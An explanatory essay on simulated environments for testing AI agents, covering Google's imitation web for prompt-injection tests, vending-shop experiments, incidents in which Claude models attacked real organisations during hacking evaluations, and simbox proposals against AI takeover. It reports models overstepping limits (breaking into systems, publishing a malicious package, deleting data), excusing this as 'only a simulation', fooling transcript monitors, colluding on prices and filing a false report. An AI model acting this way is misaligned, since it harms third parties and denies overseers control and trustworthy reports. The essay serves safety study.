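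To train and evaluate this agent, engineers have to repeatedly run thousands of actions on hundreds of sites. On the real web, some of those actions would place orders or send messages, and the sites would change from one run to the next. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the company's alternative, an isolated imitation of the web with thousands of simulated sites.

### A request that never reaches YouTube

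Suppose a user asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and download the latest episode of a podcast. The user gives no web address, so the agent has to work out the address, www.youtube.com. It opens this address in a real copy of Chrome, which runs without a visible window inside gVisor, software that isolates a program from the computer hosting it.

Normally, Chrome would look up the address on the internet and connect to YouTube. In the test, the isolated environment intercepts the connection and passes it to a proxy, an intermediary program that runs locally. The proxy returns a generated site in place of YouTube, and everything the agent then clicks or types goes to that site.

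Chrome is designed to block this kind of interception, because criminals could use it to show people a false bank page. On a secure connection, the browser requires a certificate, a digitally signed statement that the server belongs to the address. The proxy therefore creates a certificate for each site on demand, backed by a private certificate authority that the engineers have installed in the test browser, so Chrome accepts it without a warning. Outside attackers can't do this to an ordinary user unless they already have administrative control of the computer.

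This isolation doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but no request can be allowed to bypass the proxy. If the agent requests an address with no generated site, the safe response is an error page. Forwarding the request to the real site would connect the test to the internet, and developers have left other test environments connected by mistake.

### The same clean state for every run

Google's engineers start every run from an identical copy of the environment so that one run can't affect the next. Otherwise, if an agent left a toaster in a shop's basket, the next agent, asked to buy a kettle, might pay for both, and the testers would blame it for an error that the leftover toaster caused.

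Identical starts also let engineers compare how an agent handles a task on a normal page and on the same page with a malicious instruction added. Any difference in behaviour comes from the instruction or from randomness in the model's replies, and repeating both runs averages out the randomness.

But a real browser accumulates logins, old messages and half-finished orders. An agent that handles every fresh site correctly might still repeat yesterday's order because it doesn't recognise that the order went through. Testers can find such mistakes only in longer runs where the consequences of the agent's earlier actions build up.

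### An address that reveals the test

The engineers could have avoided the interception by putting all the generated sites under one test address. Google gives the example of an address beginning with "fake-sandbox-sites", which the agent would see whenever it opened a page. In Google's trials, telling the agent to visit such an address made the test less realistic and led to evaluation awareness.

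A false address is safer, however, because if the barrier fails, the request reaches only a test site or nothing, whereas a request to a shop's real address could place an order. By using real addresses, Google gains realism but gives up this second layer of protection. Engineers can restore some of it by giving the agent only invented passwords and payment details, which a real site would refuse.

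*REAL*, an earlier simulated web by Garg, Caples and colleagues, took the other approach. It offers replicas of 11 widely used websites and 112 tasks to perform on them. The replicas are publicly hosted, so they cannot use the original sites' addresses.

Even with a real address, small details can reveal a test. Google's engineers first selected each simulated attack with an extra item in the page address, but models often noticed it and realised they were being tested, according to the news site Mediasat. The engineers then moved the item to a part of the request outside the address. Certificates could be another clue, as they were in AISI's trial, because an agent able to inspect them might notice that the same unfamiliar authority issued them all.

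Mistaking real use for a test is also dangerous. Mediasat reports that a hacker group called Aur0ra repeatedly told the coding agent Cursor that the malicious operations were only a simulation. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by training agents to be less cautious whenever they suspect a test.

### Websites built and checked by other agents

Agents also detect when a site is static or half finished, so a convincing imitation needs working baskets, forms and search filters. Google has AI agents build the sites because writing hundreds of them by hand would take too long. A person describes what a user should be able to do on the site, and a research agent turns this into a specification, which for a shop might include product filters, discount codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent then writes the code.

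Critic agents open the finished site in a browser, look at screenshots, click through the pages and report faults to the builder. They check that forms reject invalid entries, the code runs without errors and pages display properly on different screens. They also check the labels that describe buttons and images to screen readers. Browsing agents can read these labels too. The critics test the site again after each repair because a repair can introduce a new fault, as in one case Google describes in its demonstration.

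These checks show that a site works, but not that it resembles the real one in the ways that matter. A real shop may change its checkout overnight, show an unexpected pop-up or charge a card twice after a slow response, while the generated shop may do none of these. If the builder, the critics and the tested agent use similar models, they may also share assumptions about how websites behave, and the critics could approve a site that is unrealistically easy for the agent.

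### Malicious instructions hidden in pages

The environment's main safety purpose is to test resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make an agent do something its user never requested. Google considers the model that plans Chrome's actions inherently vulnerable to such attacks because it reads page content to decide what to do next. Google has added a separate model to check the planned actions.

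Because the engineers control every generated page, they can put a malicious instruction in its text, images or hidden labels at any step of a task. If the attack works, the agent only sends invented data to an imitation site. A security engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand, but more than 1,000 variants a day with Mirror Dimension, according to Mediasat.

That number measures how fast Google can test, not how well the agent resists attacks. Google hasn't published the share of attacks that succeed or compared the agent's behaviour in Mirror Dimension with its behaviour on the live web. If 1,000 independent attacks all failed, the rule of three would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.3%. But variants of one attack are not independent, and real attackers keep changing their methods until one works.

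Google could measure part of the sim-to-real gap safely. It could run the same read-only tasks, such as finding a museum's opening hours, on a real site and its generated counterpart, then compare the results. Purchases and messages would be harder to compare because they take effect on the real site.

### A vending machine run by a demand formula

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run the same kind of business in simulation and in reality. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), written by its founders, tests whether a language model can operate a simulated vending machine for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine. It finds suppliers with a web search, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells a second agent to restock the machine.

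The suppliers are real companies, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o writes their replies, using facts about each company from the web. A formula determines how much customers buy. GPT-4o sets each product's reference price, basic sales figure and sensitivity to price. For example, if the sensitivity were 2, a price 10% above the reference would reduce sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random variation.

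Each model ran five times and was scored on its final net worth, which includes unsold stock at cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. Much of the simulated gain was not cash in hand. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, ended with more than the original $500 available to spend.

The results also varied widely. In Claude's worst run, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to restock the machine and announced that the business had closed. When the daily $2 charges continued, it reported them to the FBI as cybercrime. The message stayed inside the simulation, but with a working email account the agent would have sent the FBI a false report. Other models made the same delivery mistake, and few runs recovered once they had gone wrong. These breakdowns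 showed no clear link to when a model's limited working memory filled up.

### The same business with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic let Andon Labs install a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop was real, but they played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send messages outside the experiment.

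| | Simulation | First real month |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A demand formula | Anthropic employees who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o | Andon Labs' staff |
| Number of runs | 5 | 1 |
| Result | Average net worth rose from $500 to $2,218 | The shop lost money |

This is an imperfect paired test because the model, the tools and the range of products all differed. The loss alone would not show that the simulator was wrong, since two of Claude's five simulated runs also failed to increase its net worth. How the shop lost money is more informative.

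Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes, then used those codes to argue for lower prices for others. The agent also gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. The agent quoted prices for the cubes without checking their cost, and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were receiving the staff discount, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it resumed offering them within days.

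None of this could have happened in *Vending-Bench*, because its customers respond to a price by buying more or less but cannot ask for a lower one. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, the model already had this weakness, but the simulation had no customers who could expose it. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the two founders, calls real humans "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning that the simulation contains nothing like them.

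Other failures did not depend on customers' persuasion. For a time, the agent told people to pay into an account it had invented. It also described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and on 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These episodes resemble the breakdowns in the simulation, where agents also lost track of their situation. *Vending-Bench* therefore gave some warning of confusion over long periods, but no warning of the problems with bargaining.

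The office was not a typical shop either. The founders told Latent Space that they had avoided a public place partly because people might vandalise the machine, but Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. So the real trial may have exaggerated how much money an agent would lose with ordinary customers, while the simulation left out persuasion.

### Better results in the second phase

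Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic found it especially useful to make the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

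Another AI agent became the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive, which used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Employees could still mislead the agents in other ways. The shopkeeper agent and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far".

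Andon Labs has used its real shops to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The program still simulates customers' purchases. *AutoVend* (2026) lists other simulated supermarkets and online shops that researchers have built, and notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded or failed.

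In a competitive version, several agents run neighbouring vending machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents coordinated their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Price-fixing between real shops can be a crime, so a simulation is the right place to test whether agents do it. But a model that recognises the competition as a game may collude more readily than it would in a real market, and a high simulated balance doesn't show that the model would profit from real customers.

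By 2026, Andon Labs had also opened a shop with human employees and a three-year lease, and a café in Sweden. These businesses bring additional problems, such as food that spoils. Distill Intelligence, a website that tracks company news, puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor but gives no profit figure.

### Losses that a small shop can afford

Andon Labs could discover what its simulation lacked because its agents' mistakes in real shops cost little or could be reversed. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 customers and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent offered everything for $1 during a happy hour and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. By its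 own estimate, the happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fulfil and brought in $40.

The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders, so nobody had to deliver a truck. In another case, a human reviewer stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic's shopkeeper could not pay for goods itself, so a person always checked its purchases. These precautions kept the losses small, but they also mean that the trials tested the agents together with their human supervisors. The trials do not show what the same agents would have done with a company's bank account and no supervision.

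Developers of an agent that controls large payments or the only copy of a database must anticipate what the simulation left out, because they cannot wait for a serious failure to reveal it. In the shop, nobody needed to predict that customers would bargain, because they simply started doing it. Developers can still use a low-stakes trial to look for weaknesses that may carry over to riskier work. A model that gives away tungsten cubes when customers press it might also approve a fraudulent payment under pressure, so its developers should test for this before giving it access to a larger account. But running a shop well does not show that a model can be trusted with that account, because people have much more to gain by deceiving an agent that controls more money.

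## Test actions that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that the security company Irregular had built for it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but nothing intercepted their requests. In Google's simulated web, by contrast, a proxy intercepts every request, so engineers can let an agent click on anything.

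### A closed exercise with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information, called the flag. Developers use them to find out how much a model could help an attacker. Anthropic therefore ran the models without the safeguards that block hacking in its released products, so isolation was the main protection for outside systems.

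A misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew the machines were connected. In one exercise, Irregular's engineers had also given the fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain, and their background check had missed the match.

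Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the instructions for this exercise gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic says that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, because a prompt can include a target's addresses without ruling out other systems.

Anthropic began searching for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a working isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. It missed a set of transcripts that were found in August and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed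 those. The search found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

The failure rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is more informative than seven in 481 million, which isn't meaningful because the search deliberately included many tests unrelated to hacking. Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic was one of several customers affected. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's environments were also behind an incident at Meta and one of OpenAI's.

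### What the models did outside the test

Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic's first report called the most serious harm. In four runs, it failed to get the flag from its intended target and then found the real company with the matching name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the database of the company that owned the system.

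The other two incidents began when a model lost its target. An internal research model lost its target because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other possible targets and broke into one company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. It then took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

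All four models saw signs that they had left the exercise, but they interpreted them differently:

| Model | How it described the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company included in the exercise | The company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
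| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, and later a real company | The model stopped its attack |

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had been looking for the flag, as instructed, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models, the research model, stopped by itself, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

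Even the July account contained evidence against this explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. It also looked for money to pay for a phone number so it could register a PyPI account, which such an exercise would not normally require.

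In September, Anthropic changed its assessment and attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as to the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

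Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later walked the letter back. The blogger thezvi reproduces Calvin's list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Replaying the runs with edited evidence

Much of the new assessment relies on resampling, in which researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue many times. If the edit changes how often the model attacks, the edited evidence matters to its decision. In the longer replays, another Claude model generates the responses to the tested model's commands, much as a second model did in OpenAI's Codex tests.

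For Mythos 5, the researchers started the replays at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. If the model had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the number of attacks.

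Telling the model plainly that the host was live and not emulated did prevent every upload of the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The researchers also showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly called such evidence real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model was just doing its task. But in 72% of cases the original model did comment, describing the results as part of the simulation.

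Having already started the attack also seems to have made the model more likely to continue. In replays without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers inserted that reminder immediately before its next action, and in 40% when they inserted it three turns earlier.

By contrast, when Opus 4.7 was asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to enter the company's system. It acted against the site in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed its behaviour, since it already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read material without changing anything. A note from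 the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The experiments also weakened the hopeful interpretation of the research model's decision to stop. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time:

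1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might instead have continued indefinitely in most runs. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Replays have their own sim-to-real gap. The model continues from a transcript that already contains its earlier misconduct, and the invented responses may not match what real systems would have returned. Comparisons between edited and unedited replays are more reliable than the absolute rates, because both versions share most of these faults.

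### Simulating the incidents from the start

Anthropic also built new exercises in which models start from the beginning. The models can get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems, onto a realistic simulated internet. An AI auditor simulates the environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

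These rates do not predict how often the models would attack real systems, because the auditor was searching for harmful behaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. Anthropic also warns that its replication is a simulation. In every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that a model does harm only when it concludes that its surroundings are simulated. Then

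rate of harm in real surroundings = m × h,

where m is the share of real situations that the model mistakes for simulations, and h is the share of those in which it then does harm. If h is 50%, a model that makes this mistake 2% of the time does harm in 1% of real cases, while one that makes it 60% of the time does harm in 30%. The replication gives some information about h. It cannot measure m, because a model that calls a simulated internet simulated has not made a mistake.

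The formula also leaves out Opus 4.7's attack on a company that the model recognised as real. The replication found no harmful run in which a model described everything as real, so it appears to have missed this kind of failure.

Other tests suggest the newer models have improved, but not uniformly. When the researchers replayed the research model's transcript from the point where it turned to neighbouring systems, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in about 75% of replays and Opus 5 in almost none. In a separate test using ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its isolated environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all these replications, but its chart for the programming tasks shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

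Anthropic and Irregular supplied most of this evidence, which concerns their own failures. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the hacking incidents for at least eight weeks with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR's other work on Anthropic from that autumn does not replace that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR also published a report in November on how Anthropic uses AI in its research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the investigation.

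### Testing the barrier before the run

Falsely telling the models that they had no internet access did not isolate them, and it made matters worse by giving them a reason to explain away what they found. Testers need to verify that a model has no connection, regardless of what they tell it.

Before the model starts, testers can check that the test machine is unable to reach outside systems. They run an ordinary program on the machine that tries to contact an outside server they own. Every attempt should fail, and the server's log should stay empty. The testers should also open the connection once and confirm that the program gets through, since a broken program would fail even if the network were open.

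The program has to try every route from every machine in the exercise. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had their own connection, so a check from its starting machine alone could have missed the fault. Even a thorough check covers only the routes somebody thought of, so blocking all outgoing traffic by default is safer than blocking known routes one by one. The check has to be repeated before each run because configurations change.

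Testing directly for an open connection is much more efficient than looking for its consequences. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six harmful runs. A single attempt to open an outside web page from the right machine would have revealed the fault in seconds.

Irregular now plans to recheck its fictional domain names before each run, because people constantly register new domains. Testers could avoid the problem altogether by using an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. But a model could recognise such an address as a sign that it is being tested, which is why Google gave its simulated sites real addresses. That risk is acceptable when testers want to know what a model can do, but more serious when they want to know what it would choose to do.

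Some tests need internet access. Irregular argues that a test without it can lose realism because real attackers use the internet. For these tests, testers can allow only the few outside services that the exercise requires and block the rest, although the model could still misuse the services they allow.

### A test credential that opened the live database

A test copy can also fail to protect the original when both accept the same password or key. The founder of the software company PocketOS said that in April 2026, a coding agent working on a test copy of a system deleted the live database. He said the agent's credential was valid for both.

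The founder has an interest in who is blamed, so his explanation of the agent's behaviour calls for more caution than the basic design fault. That fault would be dangerous whatever the agent's reasoning, because with a shared credential, a wrong address or a misunderstood command can turn a test action into a real one, and the live database cannot distinguish the two.

Credentials for a test should therefore be valid only in the test environment. Engineers can verify this by sending the live system a harmless request with the test credential and confirming that the system refuses it. They also need to search the test environment for any other credentials left there. Backups need a separate credential, or one mistaken command could delete both the database and its backup.

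### What to tell a model about its surroundings

The clearest evidence that a model can become more dangerous when it believes it is in a simulation comes from the research model. Anthropic's researchers replayed the moment when it had backed off and inserted a sentence into its written reasoning. The model never backed off when the sentence stated that the internet was simulated, backed off in 14% of replays when the sentence was neutral, and always backed off when the sentence stated that the situation was real. The sentence appeared as the model's own thought rather than as an instruction, so a tester's statement might have a smaller effect.

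Mythos 5 responded less to such evidence. Adding signs of simulation also did not significantly change its actions, which fits Anthropic's suspicion that the simulation was partly an excuse.

Training may have encouraged models to excuse bad actions by claiming that nothing around them is real. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was not real. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no proper solution. In one training task, the model used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway".

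Anthropic had also developed training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot proceed. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, while a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

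Testers can rely less on the model's beliefs about what is real by listing the systems it may touch and stating that everything else is off limits, whether it looks real or not. The replays with Opus 4.7 suggest that this can work well, but it is still only an instruction, and Mythos 5's fading response to reminders shows that instructions can lose their effect.

A model also needs a way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to leave but could not. When the researchers told the research model that it could end, without penalty, a task it believed to be impossible, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

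### Alarms that ignore the model's explanation

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the monitor also treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

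Hiding the reasoning would not always work, because the same monitor caught the research model only by reading its written statement that it was causing harm. Its actions alone looked like a normal exercise. Claude did the final review in the search of 481 million transcripts. It found all four known incidents but could have missed others where a similar explanation convinced it, which limits how reassuring the search is.

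Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards, and its release tests now include exercises with no permitted solution. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic has restarted external tests with the new controls. Irregular disabled the affected exercise, expanded human review and formed a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's set-up with its customers, which addresses the original misunderstanding.

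Irregular points out that attacks are hard to spot in the logs of a hacking test, because nearly everything the model is supposed to do looks like an attack. An alarm on the network connection avoids this problem, because in an exercise that should have no outside connection, any message that gets out is a fault, whatever the model intended.

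## Testing a potentially dangerous AI in a sealed simulated world

Anthropic could investigate its hacking incidents and change its later tests because the damage was limited. An AI able to overpower humanity might leave nobody able to investigate a failure or correct it. Developers would then have only one real-world chance to align such a system, which means making it act as people want, and could recover from failure only in a simulation.

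Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known version of this argument in 2022. In MIRI's later edition of his essay, *AGI Ruin*, he writes that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they operate an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if misaligned.

### Why there may be only one try

The argument has five premises:

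1. Developers will build an AI that could kill everyone or take permanent control.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will do so, because people use resources it could use and might interfere with its plans.
3. Nobody will be able to undo the result and try again.
4. A careful developer cannot avoid the problem by holding back, because others will soon be able to build the same kind of AI.
5. Alignment methods that work on weaker systems in safe conditions may fail on the dangerous one.

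The first three premises are enough to make alignment a one-shot task, but one-shot tasks can succeed, as NASA's first attempt to land on Mars did in 1976. Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because he doubts that methods will carry over from weaker systems to more intelligent ones. He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he expects some faults to appear only in more intelligent ones.

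One such fault is that an AI might pretend to be well aligned to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky suggests that if we guess, knowing nothing else, that this fault is about midway in the order of appearance, then around half of the faults appear even later. No data supports this guess, and a mild form of the fault may already exist. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when its prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. If deception appears this early, many of the later faults could also appear before anyone builds an AI that can overpower humanity.

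The temptation to seize power is harder to study early, because a weak AI has no real chance of succeeding. Developers could try to create such problems in a laboratory before they arise naturally. Yudkowsky replies that developers would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work later.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a solution has to work once an AI is able to kill everyone, but that engineers can correct it only before then. They compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can repair in flight. Schiaparelli's engineers faced a similar gap, since none of their tests reproduced the way its parachute behaved on Mars. But ESA could hold an inquiry afterwards and apply the lessons to its next lander.

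### Growing up in a world without computers

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell proposed a way to create dangerous situations early and safely. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a sealed virtual world where AI agents grow up together without any knowledge of ours. Cannell points out that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and he thinks powerful AI is probably far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

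The agents start out selfish. Cannell believes a capable learner needs a drive towards "empowerment", the ability to influence its own future. A simple formal version measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes, so an agent whose actions make no difference scores zero. As the agent learns to predict others, it forms internal models of what they want. The designers then connect these models to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood it works to empower others instead of itself. If they switch too early, the agent may not learn enough about others, and if they switch too late, they may create a powerful selfish agent.

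Cannell's worlds would usually be fantasy settings in which magic replaces technology. Agents would have to work out how the magic functions, which would test their ingenuity. Designers could also include magical equivalents of real inventions, such as doomsday weapons. Simboxes could range from a simple text adventure run by a language model to an elaborate world that looks as realistic as a film.

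Human judges would score how each agent treats others when their interests conflict. Developers would then train a narrower AI to predict these scores so that they could run many more tests. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

The most promising designs would face a final test. In Cannell's example, one agent wins decisive magical power over its world. It can then sacrifice its own life to revive and empower all the other agents, or keep permanent power to their detriment. Designers could also copy the other agents out of several worlds and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in. Under Cannell's standard, an agent passes if it behaves like the most altruistic humans, even if it isn't perfect.

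Developers would then train a successful design once more, in our world. Cannell argues that this could add little training, because if developing the AI takes N training runs anyway, the simbox approach takes about N + 1.

According to the independent *Blog post review* (2022), the proposal may have important implications for alignment. One reader of *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* commented that the simbox could be a valuable guide to safe testing even if the rest of the post is wrong. This seems right, because developers could also use a sealed world to test designs based on other theories of alignment.

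### Keeping information out

A barrier around the simulation can block an AI's network requests, but people still have to look at what the AI does. Yudkowsky argues that this alone could let an AI much smarter than humans manipulate them into letting it out. A barrier also can't prevent the AI from recognising the test and behaving well until its release. AISI's agent had no access to outside networks, but it still worked out who was running its test.

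Cannell therefore relies on ignorance as well as isolation. An agent that has never heard of computers or simulations can't plan to deceive people outside its world. Ignorance also makes the agent less dangerous, because what a mind can do depends heavily on what it has learned. Cannell suggests that if Einstein had been raised in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, and more likely a farmer.

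A forum comment, *What other methods are there that would in principle allow iteration?*, argues that any method that allows repeated failures has to limit what the AI can affect, which makes it a kind of box. Developers then have to worry about information getting in as well as the AI getting out.

Keeping outside information out of the simulation would be difficult. Cannell warns that human players would bring in their own motives, although he thinks some careful human guidance may be necessary at first. He would also restrict what agents carry from one simulation to another. But he wants language models to help generate the worlds, and their training data includes a great deal about computers and AI tests. A simulated villager could mention an idea that doesn't belong in that world, so developers would have to check the simulator's output as well as the agents' behaviour.

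### Why a good result might not carry over

The agents in a simbox would be less capable than the AI that people eventually use, partly because Cannell deliberately limits their knowledge. An agent that behaves well with a village education might behave differently once it understands modern technology. Cannell proposes testing each design at many levels of ability, in some respects slightly beyond human level, and looking for trends. Designers can also use magic to give an agent of ordinary intelligence enormous power, so they can study the effects of power separately from those of intelligence. This is better than testing only weak agents with weak powers, but developers would still have to extrapolate, and fusion researchers have found that even a small increase in a machine's current can make it fail much more often.

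The number of tests may also be misleading. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials without a selfish winner would put the failure rate below about 1% at that level of ability. But Cannell expects computer memory to be so scarce that agents running on the same machines would share most of their skills and memories. Testing a hundred such agents in separate worlds would be more like testing one mind in a hundred situations than testing a hundred separately trained minds, so it would reveal little about how often the training itself goes wrong.

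A capable agent might also infer that it is in a simulation. Cannell replies that its senses and concepts would fit its own world, which would seem as real to it as ours does to us. He thinks deducing the outside world from a few observations would take something like a whole civilisation's computing power, and the developers would notice an agent using that much.

However, the agent could spoil the test without deducing anything about computers. Cannell is more concerned that agents will invent a religion in which gods reward good behaviour after death, as many human societies have. A selfish agent would then have a reason to act altruistically. He suggests designing worlds with no belief in divine judgement, or with gods who judge something unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, believed that a person's fate after death depended largely on how they died. Judges could also inspect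 the agents' thoughts, but Cannell says doing this for every important decision may take too many resources.

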